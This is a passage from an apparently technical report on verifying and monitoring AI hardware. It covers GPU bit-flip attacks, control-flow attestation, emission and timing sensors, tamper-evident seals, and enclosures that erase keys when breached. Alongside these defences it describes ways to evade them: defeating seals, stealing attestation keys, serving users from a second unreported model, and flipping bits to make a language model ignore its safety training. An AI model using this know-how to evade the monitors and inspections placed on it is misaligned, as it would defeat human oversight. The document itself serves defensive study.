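where *e* is a five-bit exponent and *f* a ten-bit fraction. Flipping the top bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and swamps the others in its layer. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, from 80.3% to 0.08%, and four other networks fell to similar levels. These were the worst results from 50 placements of each network, but eight placements were enough on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

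Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, stops this attack because it can repair a single flipped bit in each small block of data. It is optional on the A6000, and operators often leave it off because it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. The researchers got no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode also prevents the attack as they carried it out, because it gives the whole GPU to one customer.

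An operator, or an inspector who sent a few test questions, would soon notice a network that gets almost everything wrong. A subtler change is more dangerous. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used flipped bits to make a language model ignore its safety training. The paper's own attack used Rowhammer to gain control of all the GPU's memory, again with error correction off. It could copy a language model's weights and change one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library after the library had loaded. Changing that instruction cut the accuracy of several networks from as much as 80% to zero. Because it left every weight intact, hashing only the weights would have missed it.

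Error correction no longer stops every attack on these cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. Nvidia's error correction can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but it can misread three flips as one and change the wrong bit.

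With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which shut down the GPU. For about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown, programs could still use the corrupted data. The researchers took over the host computer by exploiting this delay and, separately, by flipping three bits without error correction detecting it. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The attack did not work on the newer cards they tested or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs.

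Counts of corrected errors can also warn of an attack, which makes them rise suddenly. Lin and colleagues found that Nvidia's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a monitor should read it often and track how fast it rises. A rise would not show who was responsible. The owner of an inspected machine has easier ways to change a weight, but could blame flipped bits on a hardware fault.

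### Recording the path a program takes

An attacker can also make a program misbehave without changing its code. Suppose a robot's program has four blocks of instructions: A reads the camera, B plans a movement, C checks it against a safety limit, and D drives the motor. The program should always go from B to C. If B has a flaw that lets an oversized input overwrite the address of the next block, an attacker can send the program straight from B to D, skipping the safety check. A hash of the code would still match the approved one.

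Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes so that a verifier can check it for forbidden jumps. Before the machine is deployed, the verifier builds a graph of every permitted step between blocks of code. While the program runs, a trusted recorder logs each block the program enters and sends the log to the verifier with a fresh nonce. For example, if the log shows a step from block B to block D that isn't in the graph, the verifier raises an alarm.

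The recorder can save space by chaining the blocks into one hash, as measured boot does with files, but the verifier then needs the hash of every legitimate path. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no choices has about a million paths, and loops add many more. A full log is larger but lets the verifier check each step and see where the program went wrong.

Researchers have developed control-flow attestation for ordinary processors since 2016. Extending it to GPUs is harder because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, therefore has one thread keep the log for the whole warp. If the threads take different branches, each branch gets its own entries.

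A robot's main processor also decides which program the GPU runs and when. WarpGuard therefore logs each launch and links it to the point in the processor's program that requested it.

| What the attacker changes | Example | What the prototype does |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the processor's program | Skipping a safety check | Records the path but does not check it |
| Path of the GPU's program | Calling a function that should never run | Checks each step automatically |
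| Code of the GPU's program | Editing it in memory before launch | Records a fingerprint for a person to compare |
| Choice of GPU program | Replacing the obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports obstacles | Records the choice for a person to compare |
| Launch settings | Using too few threads to process the whole image | Records the settings for a person to compare |

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard's automatic check on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. They reproduced a known attack that diverts a GPU program into the wrong function, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump.

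Logging every block slowed the eight neural networks tested by a factor of 15.5 to 120, while logging only the start of each function slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. With every block logged, the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny processed one image about every 4.5 seconds. A vehicle moving at one metre per second would travel 4.5 metres in that time. The researchers' description of the overheads as moderate is fair only for function-level logging, which can miss a jump within a function. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so dedicated tracing circuits might remove much of it.

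Ordinary processors already have tracing circuits, which suit machines that have to react within a fixed time. Intel's Processor Trace and Arm's CoreSight record a program's jumps as it runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues cite designs that use these circuits with overheads below 5%, including one that combines CoreSight with Arm's TrustZone. No comparable circuits are publicly available on Nvidia's GPUs, so these designs cannot record most of a neural network's work. The log must also be checked quickly, because control-flow attestation reports a bad jump but does not block it. For a robot, Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest putting the verifier in an isolated part of the same machine, where it could stop the motors before an unsafe command reaches them.

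WarpGuard's security depends on the operating system and GPU driver, both of which the machine's owner controls. Its log is temporarily stored in GPU memory, where an attacker who had taken over a GPU program might erase entries. The prototype also identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast checksum that does not resist deliberate forgery. The checksum is easy to replace, but protecting the log fully would probably require new hardware.

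A program can also follow the correct path when its data has been changed. If an attacker changes the robot's speed limit from 1 to 10 metres per second, the program still goes from B to C to D. Changed weights likewise pass through the same multiplications in the same order. Control-flow attestation can therefore protect the inference program from hijacking, but the verifier still needs to hash the model.

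### Checking every input

Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) observe in *EXIA* that hijacking a program in an enclave normally begins with an unexpected input. Their system therefore measures each input to the enclave, in order, and combines the results into one hash. A protected program at a higher privilege level keeps this hash, so an attacker who takes over the main program cannot rewrite it. Users compute their own hash from the inputs they sent and compare the two. The hashes differ if the machine's operator has added, changed or reordered any inputs. This method catches attacks that alter only data as well as those that divert the program's execution.

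The measurements slowed inference in two small image-recognition networks by 0.5 to 18% on AMD's SEV-SNP and Penglai, an enclave design for RISC-V processors, depending on how many images the networks processed at once. They slowed the training of GPT-2 by about 0.5%. These slowdowns are far smaller than WarpGuard's, but the comparison is only rough because the systems did different work on different hardware.

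The method works only if the verifier knows every input. That is easy for a customer who sends the questions or an auditor who supervises training on public data, but an inspector can't know in advance what a robot's camera will see. The robot could record its camera images for later checking, though this would work only if the owner could not feed the camera false images. EXIA also relies on the processor working correctly and does not cover physical attacks. A bit flipped by Rowhammer would not appear in its record, because the flip is not an input.

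### Emissions, power and timing

Physical sensors can check for changes without relying on the machine's own software. A chip draws more or less current as its circuits switch, and the varying current produces electromagnetic waves. A program that repeats the same loop a million times a second produces a signal that repeats at the same rate. An antenna near the chip or a meter on its power supply can record these signals while the approved software runs. The sensor later compares new readings with this baseline and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

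Mittelsteadt proposes fixing an emission sensor to a military drone after an inspection. The owner would have to agree and leave the chip unshielded, but the sensor would not need access to secret code, and a stolen attestation key would not affect it. However, the owner could leave the approved computer running beside the sensor and fly the drone with a different computer, so the inspector would also have to check what controls the motors.

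To show that the idea could work, Mittelsteadt cites IDEA, a 2019 study of intrusion detection in embedded systems by Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, and reports that its method detected injected malware more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt's report concludes that similar sensors could detect forbidden AI activity "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". The 99% figure does not support that conclusion because it measures only how often the method detected malware, and an inspector also needs to know how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

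Changed weights may also be harder for a sensor to detect than malware. Malware usually adds instructions, which take time and power, whereas changing a weight from 0.02 to 0.03 leaves the instructions the same and the power use almost the same. An emission sensor might therefore detect a model with a different number of layers but miss a retrained model of the same design. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the method needs further study on neural networks, whose emissions may vary with the data they process.

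Timing tests can show whether a GPU is doing work that its owner has not declared. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy. A verifier sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is secretly busy with another job, the answer should arrive late. The paper describes four types of test:

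- searching for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which occupies many GPU cores or much of the memory;
- a long chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order;
- multiplying large matrices, which uses the same circuits as a neural network;
- hashing data that should be in the GPU's memory, which takes longer if the owner has moved the data elsewhere.

An inspector could use the memory test to look for a second model. If the approved model takes up 60 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, the inspector could fill most of the rest with random data and check at unpredictable times that the data is still there. An undeclared model would then have little room on that GPU.

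These tests cannot identify the model that is running. A slow network may delay an answer, and a faster GPU elsewhere could respond in place of a busy one. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use, not proof. The tests also use power and computing time that the owner may want for other work.

### False alarms

Suppose the inspected machine has an emission sensor that takes one reading an hour and gives a false alarm on 1% of readings. In a year it takes 8,760 readings and gives about 88 false alarms, or one every four days.

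| False alarms per reading | One machine, per year | 1,000 machines, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 87,600 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 8,760 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 876 |

Now suppose that the owner tampers with the machine once a year, long enough to affect one reading, and that the sensor detects tampering 99% of the time. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 8,759) ≈ 1.1%

So about 89 of every 90 alarms would be false, even though the sensor detects 99% of real changes. An inspector who visited the site after every alarm would soon stop responding to them.

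A lasting change is much easier to recognise, because it would trigger an alarm almost every hour. The inspector could ignore single alarms and respond only to three in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once a century, and the sensor would still catch 97% of lasting changes within their first three readings. But a change lasting less than three hours might go unnoticed.

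An alarm could also trigger a remote check before anyone travels to the site, such as hashing the weights again and requesting a new attestation report. This would resolve many alarms quickly, but an attacker who had stolen the attestation key could forge the report.

### Ageing, interference and updates

False alarms are rarely independent, because whatever causes one often lasts for hours or months. Mittelsteadt notes that a chip's emissions change with wear, and that stray fields from power lines, radar jammers and other sources can affect the readings. A drone might set off its sensor every time it flew near a power line, and requiring three alarms in a row would not filter out these false alarms.

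Even modest drift can cause many more false alarms. If normal readings follow a bell curve, limits set about 2.6 standard deviations either side of the average give a 1% false-alarm rate. If wear then moves the average by one standard deviation, the rate rises to about 5.8%, or roughly 500 false alarms a year. A shift of two standard deviations gives about 2,500.

The sensor could adjust its baseline automatically, but then an owner might alter the controller in steps small enough that each looks like wear. If only the inspector can reset the baseline, false alarms may build up between visits. A reasonable compromise is to record a new baseline only after a full check of the software and weights. A second sensor away from the chip could measure background fields, so the inspector can tell interference from a change in the machine.

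An approved update that adds layers to the model will probably change the power and timing patterns, so the old baseline will cause constant alarms. An update that changes only the weights may hardly affect these patterns, so the sensor cannot confirm that the owner installed the right update. The inspector should therefore check the new model's hash, then record a new baseline if necessary.

A controller that learns as it works has no single approved hash for a monitor to check. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes running both learning and inference in an enclave that signs a report at every change to the weights. The reports form a chain, and any change made outside the enclave breaks it. The owner could still keep the chain intact while serving users from a second, unreported model, unless users check each answer for the enclave's signature. The paper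 also recommends sending the same test questions to the reported model and the public service, since a consistent difference in their answers would suggest that two models are in use.

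## Tamper-evident seals and their inspection

A seal is a label, strap or small device that bridges an opening, so that anyone who gets in has to break or change it. It is much simpler than run-time monitors and emission sensors, which need power, a baseline and somebody to answer their alarms. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) distinguishes seals from locks because a seal is meant only to record entry, not prevent it. The record is useful only if an inspector reads it correctly.

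To defeat a seal, an attacker has to get past it and then restore it or fit a counterfeit, so that the usual inspection detects nothing. Cutting the seal is not enough, because the damage is evidence of tampering. A seal that is hard to defeat when inspectors remove it and examine it closely may be easy to defeat when they only glance at it.

Seals can provide evidence that attestation cannot. If the owner uses a memory interposer to steal the attestation key and then removes the interposer, a damaged seal on the lid may be the only trace.

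### What each kind of seal records

| Kind of seal | Record made at installation | What the inspector compares | What a forger must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered mechanical seal, such as a strap, cable or metal cup | Serial number and position | Number and condition of the seal | The number, on a seal with no visible damage |
| Adhesive label | Serial number and position, sometimes a photograph | Number, printing, and signs of lifting | An identical label, or the original put back without marks |
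| Seal with a random pattern | Close-up photographs of scratches, particles or other irregularities | New photographs with the old ones | The same pattern in fine detail |
| Passive fibre-optic loop | Photograph of the light leaving the fibres | New light pattern with the old one | A loop with the same pattern, or an undetectable repair |
| Electronic seal | Secret key and time of closing | Log of openings, and a code that only the key can produce | The code, which requires the key |

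Serial numbers give the least protection. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) found signs that one manufacturer restarted its numbering with each batch, so an attacker could probably have bought duplicates. A random pattern is much harder to copy, because even the manufacturer cannot make two alike. But it only protects against substituting another seal. If an attacker can take the original off and put it back undamaged, the pattern will still match, so the seal also has to break when removed.

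As one type of fibre-optic seal closes, a blade cuts some of the fibres in its bundle at random, so light sent through the loop comes out as a pattern of bright and dark points. Other designs send light through the loop continuously, and electronics log the time of every interruption.

Most seals have to preserve the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the owner time to repair or replace them. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) instead propose seals that use what they call anti-evidence. Such a seal starts with a secret that shows nobody has opened the container, and erases it at the first opening. Enclosures that erase keys rely on the same principle.

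The Time Trap prototype, built from $8 of parts, sits inside the container and has a light sensor. Every minute it computes a new code from the time and a secret key. When light reaches the sensor, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. An inspector who opens an undisturbed container sees the current time and the correct code. An intruder who opens it a week before the inspection sees only the code for that minute and cannot work out the one the inspector will expect.

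The prototype's codes have two letters, each from a set of 13, so a random guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. Its key has only 65,535 possible values, and seeing one code narrows these to about 400. A modern version should use much longer keys and codes, at almost no extra cost. The design exposes lazy inspectors, because they cannot report the right code without opening the container and reading it. Its main drawback is that a flat battery looks the same as an attack.

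### How quickly people defeat seals

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals. By 1996 it had tested 94 designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, three electronic seals and two passive fibre-optic ones, and had defeated all of them. The 132 attacks took between three seconds and about two hours, and averaged 4.3 minutes. Tools, materials and services for one attack cost $56 on average and never more than $750.

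Ten years later the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail. The fastest attack on each design took an average of 1.4 minutes, and for half of the designs it took 43 seconds or less. Working out a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming good at it often took much longer. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal.

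These times are for one well-practised person working undisturbed, and they exclude practice time. An owner with six months and a box of sample seals can match those conditions, but a visitor to a guarded server room probably can't. The attacks also only had to pass the inspection that users normally gave each seal, so the results reflect poor inspection as well as weak seals. Few of the designs in the 1996 study were electronic or fibre-optic, and the newest seals in either study are now 20 years old. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a seal is secure because it is expensive or because a nuclear agency uses it, since Johnston's team defeated some such seals.

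### New Jersey's voting machines

Appel's study closely parallels the case of the inspected machine, because the seals were supposed to stop people from replacing a computer's software. Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, was an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's electronic voting machines. Anyone could control how such a machine counted votes by replacing one memory chip, which took less than seven minutes without seals.

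As the case went on, the state kept changing its seals. In front of the judge, Appel defeated the set that the state had proposed in December 2008. He took less than 45 minutes to remove every seal, change the chip and replace the seals. He had no background in defeating seals and had made the special tools in a home workshop in about two days.

The state then added glue and a much stickier label. Its director of elections ruined nine of these labels before getting one to stick properly. Cleaning off the residue required solvents so strong that the judge's clerk had to leave the courtroom. Johnston, who also testified, defeated these seals too.

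The inspections were also poor, so an attacker hardly needed to forge a seal. Election workers were supposed to record each seal's number when they removed it, but only half the forms in a sample of 50 from a 2008 election included one. Later that year, Appel and a team of observers watched five polling places close, and at two of them the staff left the seals on the floor.

In 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using seals and to train the people who inspected them. Appel writes that such a procedure must require officials to record which seal is on which machine, protect those records from tampering, inspect the seals regularly, train the inspectors, and act on anything suspicious. The last requirement is easy to neglect, and no county had refused to certify an election because seal numbers were missing.

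### Why training helps

During the trial, Appel handed the judge two padlock-shaped seals, one of which had been opened and closed again. The judge could not see any difference. After Appel explained the method, the judge knew where to look and could make out two small holes in one of them.

Each method of attack leaves different traces, such as a small hole, a weaker adhesive or slightly different printing. An untrained inspector tends to check the serial number, which the attacker takes care to preserve. Training takes time, and it teaches the inspector which traces to expect on a particular seal and which marks come from manufacture or ordinary wear. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, a computer security expert who practised on one type of security tape. Rubin could eventually recognise tape that somebody had lifted, but only "with great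 effort and concentration", and did not see election staff take that much care.

Johnston and colleagues found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of their attacks. These were more often changes to how people install and inspect a seal than changes to the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. That leaves about 13% for which better inspection may not help. Johnston and Garcia expected alert inspectors to improve detection dramatically, but this was their judgement, as they did not compare trained with untrained inspectors. The courtroom demonstration involved one judge and one pair of seals. The case for training is strong, but how much it would improve detection is uncertain.

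The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has made seal inspection rely less on one person's visual check. Since the 1960s it has used a metal seal with unique markings inside its cap. The inspector cuts the seal's wire and sends the seal to Vienna, where specialists check it. Wagman reports in *Small device, big effect* that the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021.

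Inspectors can verify a newer model, the field verifiable passive seal, on site. The inspector takes three reference photographs at installation with a special lens and light, and compares new photographs with them at the next visit. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that this model is still gradually replacing the metal one. The agency had also installed a new electronic seal at eight facilities in four countries.

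Wagman gives no figures for how well the new passive seal resists attack, so its advantage over the older designs is hard to judge. In Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, a researcher who has helped train IAEA inspectors expresses doubt about the seals on nuclear containers. The photographs should still help, because an inspector with a reference image does not have to remember what an intact seal looked like. The agency must keep those images where the owner cannot change them.

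### How many seals to inspect

Suppose an inspector is responsible for 1,000 sealed controllers, and the owner has altered 10 of them and restored their seals. The inspector has time to examine 200, which the owner cannot predict. As in the rechecking of a GPU's answers, the chance of finding at least one of *k* altered controllers depends on the share inspected, *f*, but here it also depends on *r*, the chance that an inspector recognises a defeated seal. It is approximately

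P = 1 − (1 − f·r)ᵏ

If inspectors always recognise a defeated seal, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they recognise a defeated seal only half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Controllers inspected | Always recognised | Recognised half the time | Recognised one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 89% | 65% | 18% |
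| 400 | 99% | 89% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 65% |

Inspectors who miss half the defeated seals have to examine twice as many controllers to do as well as inspectors who miss none. If they catch only one in ten, checking all 1,000 controllers gives the same 65% chance of finding at least one defeated seal as a perfect inspection of 100. Training inspectors may therefore be a better use of money than more visits.

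The formula assumes that each defeated seal gives the inspectors an independent chance to detect tampering. An owner would more likely use the same method on all 10 controllers, and inspectors who don't know it could miss every one. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors know the method, and they always recognise it when they do, the chance of finding at least one altered controller falls to about 45%. Sending two teams with different training, or examining some seals in a laboratory, would reduce this risk.

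Inspectors can also wrongly suspect intact seals. On average, two of the 200 controllers will have been altered. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of intact seals, they will also raise about two false alarms. They therefore need a second test, such as opening the machine, before they accuse anyone.

If the owner has altered only one controller, an inspection of 200 out of 1,000 will miss it at least 80% of the time.

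### What to seal on a server or robot

On a server, the seals should mainly protect the circuit board that holds the processor, the memory modules and the start-up firmware. Fitting an interposer requires access to the memory slots, which the seals should reveal. Unused ports and expansion slots also need sealed covers. The disks can stay outside the sealed area if the approved software hashes the weights after loading them into protected memory.

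A robot also needs seals on the cables that connect its controller to its cameras and motors, so that the owner cannot secretly connect another computer instead. The seals on New Jersey's voting machines left a similar gap. Researchers showed that they could change votes by altering the front panel of buttons, which none of the seals covered.

More seals do not necessarily give more protection. The state's last set had six kinds of seal in nine places. Johnston testified that inspectors cannot give proper attention to so many. He had seen at most three on a system, even in nuclear work. At two minutes per seal, inspecting 200 servers takes 60 hours with nine seals each, but less than seven hours with one each. A case that opens in only one place is therefore better than an ordinary case with nine labels.

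Maintenance is probably the largest practical difficulty. Workers had to open the sealed covers of New Jersey's voting machines every year or two to replace the batteries, which gave them the access that the seals were meant to control. If technicians open each of 1,000 servers once a year, about 20 will need new seals each week. The inspector can attend every repair, which is expensive, or let the owner's technicians apply the new seals, which give no evidence of what happened while the case was open. Manufacturers could avoid most of these openings by placing fans, power supplies and disks where technicians can replace them without breaking the main seal.

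A cooling vent may also let in a thin tool, so the case needs a mesh or a bent duct behind the vent, and both restrict airflow. Heat can weaken the glue on a label, and a robot's vibration can wear a mechanical seal, so more seals will look suspicious even though no one has tampered with them.

Electronic seals designed for cargo would also need changes to work in a server. The Time Trap works best in a container that lets in almost no light, and it treats rapid temperature changes as a possible attack. A server has vents and indicator lights, and it heats up under heavy load. Johnston and colleagues also tried a magnetic sensor that detects the movement of a lid and responds to changes of about 1/275 of the Earth's magnetic field. A server's fans and power cables would probably set it off unless the designer made it less sensitive.

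Engineers still have to design and manufacture secure server enclosures for this purpose, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### Tamper-evident cameras

A passive seal can show that somebody opened a machine, but not who did it or when. A camera can record both, and it may also reveal an attacker who restores the seal perfectly. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes combining attestation with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could view. Such a camera needs its own sealed case, and the IAEA already puts seals on its surveillance cameras. The camera should also number and sign each image so that the owner cannot delete or replace one unnoticed.

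A camera that takes one image every five minutes has only about a 14% chance of catching a 43-second attack on a seal. One image every 30 seconds would always catch it if the camera had a clear view, but would produce more than 500,000 images in six months, too many for people to review by eye for every rack. The IAEA has begun to use image-recognition software to review images and by mid-2025 had authorised it at seven facilities in Canada.

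The IAEA's laser curtains could also suit a data centre. The curtains detect anything that enters a defined area, so inspectors do not have to seal each container of nuclear material separately. The agency had installed them at five facilities by the end of 2024. A curtain in front of a row of racks could trigger the cameras and greatly reduce the number of images to review.

The owner can cut a camera's power, block its view or place a picture in front of the lens, and a stolen signing key would allow false footage. If the camera transmits images as it takes them, the inspector at least learns quickly that they have stopped. Cameras cannot see inside a robot that travels, and a data centre's other customers may object to being filmed. They are most useful for repairs in a fixed server room, where the footage could confirm that a technician replaced only a fan. If the technician changed a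 memory module, the footage might not show whether the new one concealed an interposer, so the inspector should open that server at the next visit even if its seal looks intact.

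## Enclosures that sense intrusion and erase keys

A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the machine's secret keys as soon as it senses an intrusion, whereas a seal leaves evidence for the next inspection. Banks have long relied on such enclosures in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that store keys and use them to sign or decrypt data. An enclosure around an AI controller's whole circuit board would also keep interposers out of its memory slots.

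Thicker walls would do much less than sensors that trigger key erasure against an owner who has six months to break in. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture for the claim that an expert could force open even the best safes within minutes, and steel has not become much harder since.

### Meshes and other sensors

In a typical HSM, a fragile foil printed with long, winding conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board. Resin holds the foil in place so that nobody can peel it off intact. A monitoring circuit inside passes a current through the tracks. If a drill cuts a track or a metal tool connects two of them, the current changes and the monitoring circuit erases the keys. Other sensors detect attacks that the foil would miss.

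| Sensor | What triggers it | Attack it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | A broken or short-circuited track | Drilling or probing through the cover |
| Light | Light inside the case | Opening the cover |
| Temperature | Unusual cold or heat | Chilling the memory so that it holds data after losing power |
| Voltage | A supply outside its normal limits | Glitching, as in the attacks on Tesla's computers |
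| Radiation | X-rays or similar | Fixing data in memory so that it survives erasure |

Finer meshes are harder to get past but also harder to make. An attacker who cannot fit a probe between the tracks may try to bypass a small patch with extra wiring and leave the rest of the circuit intact. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a patch 5 millimetres square, on a mesh 10 centimetres square, changes the mesh's resistance by about 0.25%. The monitor can measure a change that small, but copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. If the tracks are copper, warming by less than one degree has as large an effect as the attack, so the monitor has to correct for temperature very accurately.

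An attacker might also go around the mesh, for instance through the join between two halves of a case, or disable the monitoring circuit. Manufacturers can wrap a single foil around the whole module to cover the joins. They can also design the monitor so that the failure of any part erases the keys.

### Why the monitor needs a battery

The monitor needs a battery because it has to work while the machine is switched off in storage or transit. Otherwise, an attacker could open the case then without leaving a trace. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that even a brief loss of power has to count as an intrusion, since somebody could have altered the monitor during the gap. A flat battery therefore erases the keys even if nobody has tampered with the machine.

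Operators of hardware security modules prepare for the loss of keys by keeping copies of important secrets in several modules in different places. That works for the key that decrypts a model's weights, but not for an attestation key, which is good evidence only if a single machine has it. After a battery failure, the inspector would have to examine the machine again and record a new public key. This examination has to be as thorough as the first one, because the owner could let the battery run down on purpose, alter the machine, and claim that the failure was accidental.

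### Keys made from the cover

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a measurable irregularity, unique to one object, from which a circuit can derive a key. If the irregularity is in the cover, the machine doesn't have to store the key while powered off, and a hole in the cover changes the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exploring PUFs for AI chips because PUFs could remove the need for a battery.

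The best-documented prototype is B-TREPID, which Vincent Immler and colleagues presented in 2018. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a foil of 18.5 by 9 centimetres, about 0.3 millimetres thick, that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 millimetres wide, with an insulator between them. Electrodes form a small capacitor where they overlap, and manufacturing differences give each capacitor a slightly different value. Because the thickness of the electrodes affects many capacitors at once, the circuit measures differences between pairs, which gives 128 usable values, called cells. Measuring them all takes about 50 milliseconds.

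The machine derives its key from these values as follows:

1. At the factory, the circuit measures the cells and rounds each value to one of a few levels. Call the result X.
2. It picks a random key and adds redundancy with an error-correcting code, which gives a codeword C.
3. It stores only W = C ⊕ X, known as helper data, and discards C, X and the key.
4. At each start, it measures the cover again, obtains X′, and computes W ⊕ X′. If X′ equals X, the result is C.
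5. If a few cells have changed, the result is C with a few errors. The code corrects them, and the machine recovers the key and decrypts its other secrets.

If somebody damages the cover badly enough, the code can't correct all the errors. The machine then derives the wrong key, and its secrets stay unreadable even though no circuit was running when the damage occurred.

The hard part is choosing how many errors to correct. Suppose a cover has cells with levels from 0 to 7. The table shows the levels of six cells on a warm day and after someone drills a small hole. The other cells don't change in either case.

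| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| On a warm day | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| With a small hole | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The warm day changes three cells and the drilled hole changes two. An error-correcting code that fixes any three wrong cells recovers the key on the warm day, but it also recovers the key after the drilling. A code that fixes at most two is worse, because it still recovers the key after the drilling but fails on the warm day.

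The size of each change is a better way to tell heat from a hole. Heat moved the cells by one level, while the hole moved them by four and five, so a code that corrects only one-level changes would separate the two cases. Immler and a colleague proposed such codes in 2019. Heat can cause larger changes in real covers, however. In measurements that Garb and colleagues analysed, heating a cover from 20 to 60 °C moved most cells by up to 700 points on the circuit's scale, and a few by as much as 1,500. With levels 500 points wide, as in an earlier design, that is a change of up to three levels. A smaller hole might also cause smaller changes.

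### How many guesses a hole leaves

Garb and colleagues adapted the wiretap code, a method from communications theory in which the sender adds randomness so that a receiver with a fairly clear signal can read a message but an eavesdropper with a noisier signal cannot. Here the clear signal comes from the intact cover, with ordinary noise and some change in temperature, and the noisier signal comes from a cover with a hole in it. In simulations based on measured covers, their code recovered a 306-bit secret with one to four failures per million starts. They calculated that an attacker who drilled a hole would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, which is infeasible. The design tolerates temperatures from 5 to 35 °C. That suits an HSM in a cool room, but a cover close to a working AI chip would probably get much hotter.

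Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, showed that an attacker needs far fewer than the claimed 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. They consider an attacker who drills into the machine while it is off, switches it on, and intercepts the measured values on a single wire before the machine detects the damage. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys 23 of the 128 cells, and the attacker can read the other 105. With eight levels, each cell holds three bits, so only 23 × 3 = 69 bits are missing. The attacker needs at most 2⁶⁹ guesses, and fewer if the code's redundancy reveals some of the missing bits. A computing cluster testing 10¹⁵ guesses a second would try them all in about a week.

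Maringer and Hiller also prove a limit that applies to any code. If the helper data reveal nothing about the secret and the key fails at most once in a million starts, 100-bit security against this attacker takes at least 389 cells, three times as many as B-TREPID has. For the 128-bit security common in cryptography, a cover with eight levels needs at least 459 cells, and about 1,500 are certainly enough. With four levels, about 1,400 are enough, so coarser rounding can reduce the number of cells that guarantees this security. Finer electrodes could fit that many cells onto a foil, so the analysis is a reason to build a denser cover.

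Even a dense cover protects the key only until the machine has started. After that, the key is in the chip, where an attacker who drilled in quickly could try to read it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rebuilding a PUF key might take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds. A running machine therefore also needs active sensors, which it can power from the mains.

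### Radio reflections inside a case

Wrapping a whole server in fine foil would be expensive, and technicians could not open and reseal it. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits, the other receives, and the signal between them depends on how radio waves bounce off everything in the case. A foreign object changes the reflections. For each frequency *k*, the system compares the present signal strength *Hₖ* with a reference *Rₖ* recorded when the case was closed:

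dₖ = 1 − 2HₖRₖ / (Hₖ² + Rₖ²)

dₖ is 0 if the strengths are equal and 0.2 if one is twice the other. The system averages dₖ over several hundred frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and raises an alarm when the average is too high.

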